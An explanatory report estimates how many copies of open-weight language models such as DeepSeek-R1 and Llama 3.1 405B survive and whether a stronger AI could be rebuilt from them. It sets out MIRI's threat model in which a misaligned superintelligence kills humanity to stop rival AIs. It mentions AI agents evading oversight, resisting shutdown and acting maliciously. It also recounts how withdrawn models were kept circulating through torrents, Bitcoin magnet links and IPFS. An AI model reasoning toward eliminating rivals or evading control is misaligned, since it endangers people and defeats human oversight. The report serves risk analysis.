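# Surviving copies of open-weight AI models, and whether a more powerful AI could be rebuilt from them

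## What model weights are and why surviving copies could matter

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Some developers keep their weights secret, but others, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, have published the weights of many of their models online. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a working copy that the developer cannot switch off.

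Those copies could outlast AI development. A government might outlaw it, the industry might collapse, or a hostile AI might try to stop anyone from building another. In each case, somebody could use an old copy stored on a disk as a seed, the starting point for a more capable AI. How far they would get depends partly on storage and hardware, and a good deal on how much anyone can improve a finished model.

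### From training run to file

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because its design is public and fairly simple. The "405B" stands for 405 billion weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the model in *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

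Training starts with the weights set to random numbers. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The program replaces each token with a list of 16,384 numbers and passes the lists through 126 layers of multiplication and addition, which mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. The last layer outputs an estimate of the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

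The program then compares the estimate with the token that actually followed. For each weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have given the correct token more probability, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, this process, called gradient descent, turned the random numbers into a model that could write. Engineers did not choose the values, and nobody can say what most of them mean.

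At that stage the model is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples.

Running the model uses the same arithmetic but does not change the weights. The model produces probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation.

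Training a model takes far more computation than running it. According to the book's supplement, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 septillion operations (38 followed by 24 zeros), while processing a 1,000-token passage takes about 810 trillion. Training uses roughly six operations per weight per token and running uses two, so nearly all of the difference comes from the amount of text used in training. With the computation Meta used to train it, the finished model could process about 47 billion 1,000-token passages.

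Training left Meta with a set of files. At two bytes per weight, they total 810 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary external hard drive. Copying them requires no expertise or retraining, and each copy is identical to the original. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* packages the weights with the program that runs them, in a form that works on six desktop operating systems. The user still needs a big enough computer, which is a serious requirement for a model of this size.

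Meta published neither the program that trained the model nor the text it learned from. Someone with a copy of the files can run the model, alter it or train it further, but without that program and text they cannot repeat Meta's training process with one step improved.

Most large models released since Llama 3.1 405B are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Their developers therefore report both the total number of parameters (all the weights) and the number of active parameters (those used for any one token).

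### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Whether outsiders can keep a copy of a model depends on whether its developer releases the weights. With a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, users send text to the company's servers and get text back, but the weights stay on the servers. If the company and its servers disappeared, the model would be lost too, unless somebody had stolen a copy.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as the main families. He reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. "Fully open" is the less ambiguous name for these. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data behind them but not all of it.

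People often call all of these "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the label overstates what most developers release, since nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone. A fully open release also preserves the method used to make the model. After a collapse or a ban, people with such a release and enough computing power could change that method and train a new model from scratch, while people with only the weights would have to build on the existing model.

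Most releases also carry a licence. According to Lambert, these range from permissive terms that allow nearly anything to custom contracts with revenue thresholds and lists of forbidden uses, and much of this is untested in court. Licences matter little here because users can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it, and someone already breaking a ban on AI development would be even less likely to obey a licence.

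The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that once a model's weights are public, other people can customise the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and the developer cannot take access back. Customising a model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one, and the agency expected that gap to keep widening. A hosting site can delete its files, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

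Customising a model by altering its weights produces a new model, called a derivative. Derivatives are one reason it is hard to tell how many copies survive, even with download figures. The copies also differ greatly in size and capability. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing them, were about 400 times the size of others. A surviving copy could be a toy model or something close to the best public model of its day.

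### Three ways development could stop

The first case is a ban on developing superintelligence, which is a goal of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares heads. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for a worldwide halt and defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. As preparation, it proposes an "off switch", in which governments would identify the parties involved, track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. These measures apply to organisations, chips and buildings, but not to weights that people have already saved to private disks, so anyone planning to break the ban would begin with a trained model. Inspectors would need to know how much work remained and whether it required enough chips for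 them to notice.

A collapse of the industry is a different problem, because nobody would be looking for the copies. If a war or a long economic breakdown put the chip factories and large data centres out of action, disks left in drawers would survive through neglect. A copy of Llama 3.1 405B would be more valuable than it is today, because perhaps nobody left could repeat the calculation that produced it. It would also be harder to use, since working computers, electricity and people who understood the software would all be scarce.

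A superintelligence that already exists might try to prevent rivals by destroying the surviving copies. It would be better than people at finding them, and it could also attack the hardware or people.

### The rival-AI argument

Chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers an AI's motive for wiping out humanity, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*. Several shorter pieces by the same circle each spend a few lines on one part of that motive, the risk that humans could build a rival AI. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, writes that humanity, having just produced one superintelligence, "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked". MIRI lists the same point under "competition for control".

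Both pieces refer to an AI's goals. As MIRI uses the word, an AI has a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings. A chess program that always plays to win has a goal in this sense.

1. People build a superintelligence whose goals are not the ones they intended.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over resources and events. Anything that could take this control away is therefore an obstacle.
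3. The people who built the first superintelligence still have the knowledge and the machinery to build a second, and so do their competitors.
4. Humans by themselves may be no match for a superintelligence. A second superintelligence with different goals could be.
5. To rule this out, the first one could watch everybody indefinitely, while some of them tried to evade the watching, or it could kill them. Killing them is easier.
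6. A superintelligence that places no value on human lives therefore has a reason to kill everyone, even if it has nothing to fear from people as such.

Step 5 comes from a footnote in which Soares weighs killing people against "pervasive monitoring" and asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists alive. MIRI is a little more guarded, saying that an AI is likely to eliminate its rivals if it has an easy way to do so. Critics dispute the step, mainly because they think monitoring people would take few resources.

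Yudkowsky (2024) supports step 3 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, although he was answering a different claim, that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's small share of the sun's energy. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build a new one, and that if OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other firm would carry on. According to a published summary of his interview on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, he named competing AIs and nuclear weapons as the ways people could still threaten a superintelligence.

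Stored weights matter to step 3, which currently rests on people's knowledge and the machines they have. If copies of good models also survive, people might not have to repeat the most expensive part of the work, and a superintelligence that had destroyed every AI company would still have reason to worry. But if a copy is a poor starting point for building a more powerful AI, its survival adds little to the danger people already pose to the superintelligence.

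Soares and MIRI also make arguments that do not depend on rivals. Soares calls the conclusion "overdetermined" because he thinks an indifferent AI would also kill people by using up the sunlight and living matter they depend on. MIRI adds that waste heat from very fast industrial growth could make the planet uninhabitable. Showing that surviving copies are harmless would not weaken either argument.

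### What "threatening" can mean

People who call a surviving model dangerous may have quite different abilities in mind, and evidence that a model has one ability is often poor evidence that it has another.

The most familiar worry is that people will misuse a model to do serious harm that they could not easily have done without it. A model can be dangerous in this way even if it has no prospect of becoming more powerful. Özcan and colleagues, drawing on the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, describe a broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, in tasks from creating pathogens to carrying out cyberattacks. They also note that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had happened by mid-2025.

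A model can also be a threat because it speeds up AI research. This ability matters most in a surviving copy used as a seed for more powerful AI, since a copy that does useful research can help build its successor, which can then help build the next. MIRI expects this feedback to produce what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". It is less clear how strong the feedback would be with a few salvaged computers instead of an industry's data centres.

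Competing with a superintelligence would require far more. MIRI suggests picturing one, at a minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week, each would do nearly two hundred years of thinking. Present systems are far less capable. According to the Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that they could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. However, the article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

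Which of a model's abilities matter depends on the situation. Officials enforcing a ban have to worry about both misuse and research. After a collapse, a model that could only help with research might sit unused for years for lack of machines, while one that could help with a weapon might be used sooner. Neither ability is enough for the rival-AI argument, which requires the copy to lead, in however many stages, to something a superintelligence would have reason to fear.

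### The questions in order

Readers can judge whether a more powerful AI could be rebuilt from surviving copies by working through a series of questions in order, because a firm "no" to an early question makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. How many copies of capable open-weight models exist, and who holds them?
2. Can a developer or a government take a released model back?
3. If someone tries to destroy every copy, how could they know they had succeeded?
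4. What hardware, software, power and skill does a surviving copy need before it runs at all?
5. What can it do as it stands, in each of the three senses of "threatening"?
6. How much could further training add, and at what cost in computing power?
7. How much could people add without touching the weights, by giving the model tools, memory, fellow agents or more time to compute?
8. Could all of this together turn a surviving copy into a rival to a superintelligence, before the superintelligence put a stop to it?

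## Estimating how many copies exist

Nobody keeps a register of model copies. The nearest substitute is Hugging Face's download count, which reaches tens or hundreds of millions for a popular model. Here, a copy means a complete, readable set of one model's weights on one storage device, because that is what matters for rebuilding an AI. There are far fewer such copies than downloads. Estimating their number from the download count requires several corrections, only some of which are supported by good data.

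### What the counter counts

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 of the main open language models. For the early period they used monthly figures from Hugging Face, and since July 2025 they have read the site's download counters daily. They define a download as any web request to the address where Hugging Face hosts a model's files. By that definition, a request from a person or a program counts even if the transfer stops halfway.

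Much of the excess comes from software. Tools that work with language models usually have automated tests that run whenever the code changes, and a test may download the model again each time. A rented cloud machine that starts with an empty disk also has to download it again. One company can add thousands to the download count this way and end the month with one copy or none. Lambert and Brand say that automated tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals, particularly for small models, which are quick to download and cheap to test with.

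In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) put its user base at 13 million in 2025. By 23 May 2026, one small Qwen model that reads both text and images had 206.8 million downloads, or about 16 for every user. People can download most models without an account, so the comparison is loose, but it seems very unlikely that so many different people wanted this one model.

Some of the counts for very large models also look odd. By the same date, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million downloads, while the chatbot version, which most people would want, had 3.9 million. A few automated systems repeatedly downloading the base version would explain this better than users preferring it five to one.

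The counter also misses copies. It covers only one site, and people also get models from others, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A company that downloads a model once and installs it on 500 servers appears as one download. Cloud providers store their own copies of popular models and supply customers from those. A few well-equipped hosts can also serve many people from a handful of copies. Lambert and Brand give the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025. By January 2026 it was producing 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies running the models, but it had no comparable presence in the download figures.

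The download counts also contain noise. Lambert and Brand found large unexplained spikes in the older daily data and filtered them out. They give two totals for their tracked models up to March 2026, "over 3 billion" and 2.04 billion, and the filtering is the most likely reason for the difference. If so, they discarded about a third of the recorded downloads as suspicious, and the remaining downloads may not all have left a copy behind.

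### Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek

Lambert and Brand report that Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, had been downloaded 942.1 million times by March 2026, and Meta's Llama family 476.0 million times. DeepSeek had 128.2 million downloads by January 2026, slightly more than Mistral. Qwen passed Llama only in September 2025, when both had about 325 million, and was downloaded 153.6 million times in February 2026 alone.

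According to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026), Hugging Face's summer report, from August 2026, put Qwen downloads at about 2.045 billion for the first seven months of the year, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. That is more than twice what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen's whole history up to March. Some of the difference is growth, and some may be because Lambert and Brand leave out models that do not write text, such as embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with others.

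In August 2026, Alibaba announced a still larger figure of more than 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported this as the total for the previous six months, but eWeek described it as a cumulative total across all platforms.

The cumulative reading fits the other figures better. Lambert and Brand's data imply that Qwen had roughly 670 million downloads by the end of 2025, assuming January's total was about midway between December's and February's. Adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for January to July gives about 2.7 billion, which leaves a plausible 300 million or so for ModelScope and other sites. On the six-month reading, those sites would have to account for well over a billion downloads in half a year. The sum is approximate and mixes two lists of models, but it suggests that Alibaba and Hugging Face are describing much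 the same activity over different periods and sites.

None of these totals is a good estimate of the number of copies. They do not even show which family has the most copies of models worth keeping, because most downloads are of models too small to matter.

### Correcting for size

Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. According to theCUBE Research, these shares cover only models whose publishers declare a parameter count.

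Many of the small models are not chatbots. The most downloaded one is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model with about 23 million parameters, which cannot write a sentence. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that it had 255.4 million downloads in a July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models, 9.1% of the sample's total. In a breakdown of the 50 most-downloaded publishers on Hugging Face, 40% of downloads went to models with fewer than 100 million parameters. A model this small is not a serious starting point for building a more powerful AI.

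Counting only language models shifts the distribution towards larger models, but those under 10 billion parameters still make up about three quarters of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. The most popular bracket is 7 to 9 billion, with a third of the total.

The largest models have fewer downloads, but the counts are still large. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters as of 23 May 2026, which together have about 119 million downloads. DeepSeek-R1 leads with 24.8 million, followed by Llama 3.1 405B with 20.6 million, DeepSeek-V3 with 16.5 million, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 16 million and Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 11.7 million.

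This changes the ranking of the families. Qwen has by far the most downloads overall, but most are of small models, and its only entry among those ten had 3.8 million. DeepSeek has a fraction of Qwen's total but accounts for 47% of downloads in the largest size class. Surviving copies of very large models are therefore probably more often DeepSeek's than Qwen's.

Size is only a rough guide to capability. A recent model with 30 billion parameters can be better than an old one several times as big, so a strict cut-off at 100 billion would exclude some good candidates. It would still be a much better guide than the raw totals, which count a model for sorting search results the same as DeepSeek-R1.

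Downloads also cluster on a few models at every size. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), a Chinese article on the summer report, 85.6% of the nearly 3 million public models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of them, or a few tens of thousands of models, accounted for 99.2% of the downloads.

### Copies under other names

Searching only for a developer's own files misses the derivatives that other people publish under new names, most of which contain nearly everything in the original. A fine-tuned model is a full set of weights, most of them only slightly changed. A quantised model stores each weight with fewer bits, which can shrink the file to a quarter of its original size but makes the model somewhat worse. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from it, but it can still do most of what the original did.

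Adapters are the exception. An adapter is a small file of adjustments that a program applies on top of the original weights. It is useless without those weights, so it counts as a derivative but not as a copy.

Published counts of derivatives vary widely. Hugging Face's spring report gives more than 113,000 for Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model whose publisher tagged it with the name. The summer report gives 151,448, while Alibaba said at about the same time that there were more than 300,000. By the end of November the number on Hugging Face had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Lambert and Brand count more strictly, leaving out derivatives with five downloads or fewer and files merely converted for use on personal computers. Their count does include adapters, and the others probably do too, so 170,000 derivatives should not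 be counted as 170,000 more copies of Qwen.

The conversions that Lambert and Brand leave out matter here because they are often complete models in a convenient form. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of the summer report, lists 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face. Qwen's own team had published 54 of them, and volunteers and other companies had made the rest.

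Those volunteers' versions make up a large share of downloads. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) traced each download back to the developer of the original model. In September 2026, 38% of the downloads it credited to Qwen were of files in other people's accounts. The share was 70% for Mistral and 8% for OpenAI's open-weight models. The site's articles are machine-written, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but the pattern agrees with the GGUF figures. If Mistral deleted everything in its own account, the files that make up most downloads of its models would still be available.

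Large companies also publish adapted copies of other developers' models. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones. The chip maker AMD uploaded many converted models of that size but no original ones. An American company's archive may therefore contain a Chinese developer's weights under a different name.

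Searching by name can also overcount a model's copies. A search for DeepSeek-R1 would include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as DeepSeek-R1 itself. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, training an existing Qwen model on text that R1 had generated. The result is an altered copy of the Qwen model, about one twentieth of R1's size, and contains none of R1's weights.

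### Where the copies sit

The best-known copies are on public hubs, but Hugging Face also hosts many private models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told The Decoder some time ago that it had nearly as many private models as public ones, each accessible only to the organisation that owned it. Some of those private models will be fine-tuned versions of Llama or Qwen, and no public count of derivatives includes them.

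Cloud companies and businesses that run models for customers keep copies close to their machines, because fetching hundreds of gigabytes from a hub at every restart would be slow. Ordinary companies have their own servers and backups. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but an account does not show what its owner has saved or how many times.

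Individuals mostly have the smaller models, which fit on a laptop, though some hobbyists may keep a very large one on an external drive. Nobody has counted the copies on disconnected drives, and there is no obvious way to do so, since these drives can't be detected remotely.

People also delete files, but the download counter never goes down. Hugging Face's spring report cites research that found the average open model held people's attention for about six weeks. Someone who has moved on to a newer model has good reason to delete the old one, particularly if it fills most of a drive. But a company may keep a model in its backups for years because nobody has got round to removing it.

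How much a model is used is a poor guide to how many copies people have kept. Llama's share of open-model text on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after Meta's disappointing Llama 4 release. The hosts had presumably stopped offering the models, but that didn't delete the copies on other people's disks.

### How BitTorrent works without a central host

Some copies spread through BitTorrent, which has no download counter. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 by posting a magnet link on X. A file-sharing program can use such a link to find and download the model by BitTorrent. One version of the model has since had 21.2 million downloads on Hugging Face, but that figure excludes downloads through the magnet link. Copies of Meta's first LLaMA model had also spread by BitTorrent earlier in 2023, after a leak.

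With an ordinary download, one server sends the whole file to each person who asks. If the server goes down, the downloads stop. BitTorrent lets the people who want a file supply it to each other.

The publisher's program cuts the file into thousands of pieces and calculates a hash for each one. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the piece changes. The program then lists all the hashes and calculates a hash of the list. That last hash is the essential part of the magnet link, so a link short enough to fit in a social media post can identify a file of any size.

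A downloader's program then has to find computers that hold the file. It can ask a tracker, a server that keeps a list of their addresses, or it can do without one and search a distributed hash table, a directory shared among the participating computers. Each computer stores a small part of the directory. If the file's entry is not in its part, it returns the addresses of computers whose parts are closer to the entry. After a few steps, the program reaches a computer that lists those holding the file.

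The program gets the list of hashes from one of those computers and checks it against the magnet link. It then requests different pieces from different people, checks each piece against its hash and discards any that don't match. It offers each matching piece to others as soon as it has checked it. Mistral could therefore have gone offline once the first downloaders held all the pieces between them.

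Torrents of unpopular files often die within weeks, because no one can finish the download if nobody online has a particular piece. But anyone who kept a complete copy can reconnect years later, and the old magnet link will work again for everybody. Someone who finds an old drive can also use the torrent's hashes to check whether the weights on it are intact.

BitTorrent programs show which computers are sharing a file at a given moment, but not how many people downloaded it and then disconnected. A torrent with three people online might therefore have left behind three copies or 30,000.

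### A low and a high estimate for one model

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasonable model to try this on because it is the most downloaded of the very large models. DeepSeek released it in January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

Most of the model's 24.8 million recorded downloads cannot have been complete. The files total about 0.7 terabytes. If every request had fetched all of them, Hugging Face would have sent out about 17 million terabytes by late May 2026, or about 36,000 terabytes a day for sixteen months, for a single free model. The typical request much more likely fetched a small part of the files or checked whether they had changed.

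Estimating the number of copies from the count requires three assumptions. The percentages and multipliers in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers with better information can substitute their own.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded downloads by 23 May 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 24.8 million | 24.8 million |
| Illustrative assumption: share that put a complete set of weights on a disk that had none | 0.1% | 2% |
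| Complete new downloads | 24,800 | 496,000 |
| Illustrative assumption: share that people have kept | 10% | 50% |
| Kept downloads | 2,480 | 248,000 |
| Illustrative assumption: further copies for each kept download | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Estimated copies** | **about 3,700** | **about 740,000** |

The low estimate assumes that 999 of every 1,000 requests are tests, repeats or partial fetches, and that nine in ten people who downloaded the whole model have since deleted it. The high estimate assumes that one request in 50 is a genuine download and that half of those copies survive. The last assumption accounts for backups, extra servers inside a company, and copies that came from ModelScope, torrents or another person's drive.

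The high figure is 200 times the low one, mostly because the share of requests that were complete new downloads differs by a factor of 20 between the columns. Hugging Face could narrow that range considerably, because it can see how much data it sent for each request. The share that people kept contributes a factor of five and would be much harder to estimate without a survey. The number of further copies contributes only a factor of two, although it is the least certain of all because a single large host could make hundreds.

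Neither estimate includes versions of R1 in other people's accounts. Other people's versions of Qwen attract 38% of Qwen's traffic. If the same is true of R1, both totals would rise by about 60%. Most of the increase would come from quantised or fine-tuned versions, and whether those count as copies of R1 depends on how a copy is defined.

For some purposes the number of separate holders matters more than the number of copies. Ten backups in one company's data centre could all be destroyed by one fire or erased on one instruction from management. The kept downloads in the table give a rough estimate of between about 2,500 and 250,000 holders, though some people will have downloaded the model more than once.

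Even at the low estimate, finding every copy would be hard. The number would fall below 250 only if fewer than one recorded download in 100,000 led to a copy that still exists, which seems too low a rate for the model that made DeepSeek famous. Applying the table's assumptions to the ten most-downloaded giants gives between 18,000 and 3.6 million copies.

Some large models may have very few surviving copies. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight releases, lists two models released on 4 September 2026. About a week later, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 410,100 downloads, which gives between 60 and 12,000 copies under the table's assumptions. K2-Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, had about 1,200 downloads, which gives between 0 and 36 copies. A new and little-known model probably attracts fewer automated requests, so the true figure may be near the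 top of that range or above it. If Hugging Face and the developer had both lost their files that week, K2-Horizon might have survived on only a few dozen disks or been lost entirely.

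## Trying to take a released model back

Developers, websites and governments have all tried to withdraw AI models after other people had downloaded them. The easiest methods are to send a copyright notice to a site that hosts the files or, if the developer published the model itself, to delete its page. Bans and export controls take longer, and a government can usually enforce them only within its own borders. These efforts have often made a model harder to get, but in all the best-documented cases, copies stayed in circulation.

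### Copyright notices against LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan on a Friday in early March. Torrents of the model soon spread, and one person used Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub to ask the company to add a torrent link there. Meta stood by its release policy and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

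A torrent has no central host to complain to, but Meta could complain to GitHub about llama-dl, a script for downloading the weights written by a programmer who goes by shawwn. On 20 March, a company called OpSec Online sent GitHub Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which gave only that project's address. Hundreds of other users had copied the project into their own accounts, and the sender claimed that most of those copies infringed Meta's rights too. GitHub disabled all 403 projects, including the original.

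One letter had removed 403 pages, but those pages held a convenient script for downloading the weights, which were still in the torrents and on people's disks. The weights had also left Meta's control by more than one route. In *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*, shawwn said that the files the script downloaded came from Facebook itself, not 4chan.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked what Meta had done to limit the damage and requested copies of any takedown notices. They seemed to doubt that such notices would achieve much. They wrote that a company can keep updating a closed model as people find ways to abuse it, but that an open one, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".

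The notices may have had most effect on people who meant no harm. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, but people using the leaked files showed no such restraint. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution similarly told CyberScoop that he thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model that was still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

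Nobody found out whether a longer campaign would have worked better. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and the leaked model soon mattered little.

### The plan to put LLaMA on Bitcoin

Three days after the notice to GitHub, a developer posted instructions for making the leaked model permanently available through Bitcoin. Thousands of computers store copies of Bitcoin's transaction record, the blockchain, so no single company can delete an entry. A technique called Ordinals lets people attach other data to a transaction.

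According to ITPro's *Calls for AI models to be stored on Bitcoin gain traction*, the blockchain would hold a small text file, called a goatfile, containing magnet links to torrents of the weights. Adding one would cost $10 to $20. Headlines about storing AI models on Bitcoin were therefore misleading. Storing the weights themselves would be impractical. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes. Bitcoin adds a block of at most about 4 megabytes roughly every ten minutes, so the model would fill every block for seven and a half months.

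The links would last as long as Bitcoin does, and no website could delete them. But a magnet link only works while somebody is sharing the file, so the plan would not preserve the weights themselves. Someone who found the weights on an old disk years later could still look up the link and start sharing them again.

The plan's supporters also wanted to make the files easy to use. According to crypto.news' *Bitcoin Ordinals and IPFS leveraged by AI community to resist Facebook takedowns*, they put a website of instructions on IPFS, a file-sharing network with no central server. A developer known as Cocktail Peanut planned to connect the scheme to Dalai, a simple program for running LLaMA at home. Meta's takedown notices had given these people a reason to build distribution channels that such notices could not shut down.

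### Developers who delete their own models

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The researchers said they had "accidentally missed" a safety test, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it can, for example, produce violent content.

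404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. One re-upload, amazingvince's *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, has a permissive licence and a name that makes fun of the withdrawal.

Businesses had been just as quick. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the hosting company had the largest version running for customers around the time Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep updating that service with the best fine-tuned versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, of which WizardLM-2 was one. A search of the company's catalogue for "WizardLM" could therefore have missed it. After the withdrawal, Novita AI offered the model as a paid service under Microsoft's name for it,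 on the page *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*.

Microsoft reasonably wanted to stop distributing a model it had not tested, and deleting the files achieved that. But the public could still get the same model from other suppliers.

Much the same thing happened in 2026. Microsoft (2026) released an image generator called Mage-Flow on 22 July and then removed it from Hugging Face. A user who had saved the files around 30 July uploaded them again unaltered, with checksums so that others could verify this (M-vdBerg, *Mage-Flow*). The user offered to take the copy down if the rights holder asked.

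Microsoft might have trouble insisting that copies of Mage-Flow be removed, because it released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files. Meta could complain about copies of LLaMA because it had never given the public permission to share it. DeepSeek also released R1 under the MIT licence, so it would have little basis for a copyright notice against the thousands of people who probably hold a copy.

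### What happened to Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best figures on the effect of deleting a model come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway published in 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the image collection used to train it included child sexual abuse material. People were also using the model to make more. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes asking Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, why they still offered it.

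Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation" of material it no longer maintained. Hugging Face had kept the model up after an earlier takedown request, but marked its page as having disputed rights. The request was later dropped, according to the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*.

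The deletion caused some inconvenience. Some software had Runway's address written into it. Nair, who works with the image-generation library Diffusers, warned users in a post that one way of loading models would now fail unless they had a saved copy, and explained how to point the software to another address. A newcomer, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the missing page was a problem with their account and asked for access. Another user replied with a link to a page with the same content.

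That page belonged to a volunteer account set up to preserve old versions of Stable Diffusion. The account had the model by 7 September, nine days after Runway deleted it from the same site. Another re-upload, ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, points to a file whose hash matches that of Runway's original, so users know they are getting the same weights.

Download figures show roughly how much demand fell. Hugging Face recorded more than 6 million downloads of Runway's version in the month before the deletion. An early snapshot of the volunteers' page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, lists 3.77 million downloads, and a later one lists 2.36 million. These figures count recent downloads, since an all-time total could not have fallen. By the later snapshot, the replacement page was getting at least 60% fewer downloads than the original had.

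The deletion probably caused only part of that fall. Downloads of the main model dropped by 37% between the two snapshots, and downloads of a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture dropped by 86%, although nobody removed anything in that period. People were moving to newer image generators anyway. Some of the original traffic came from software that stopped working when the address disappeared, and some users went to Civitai or other copies. The deletion may have reduced downloads by about a third at first, but we can't tell from the figures how many people gave up on the model.

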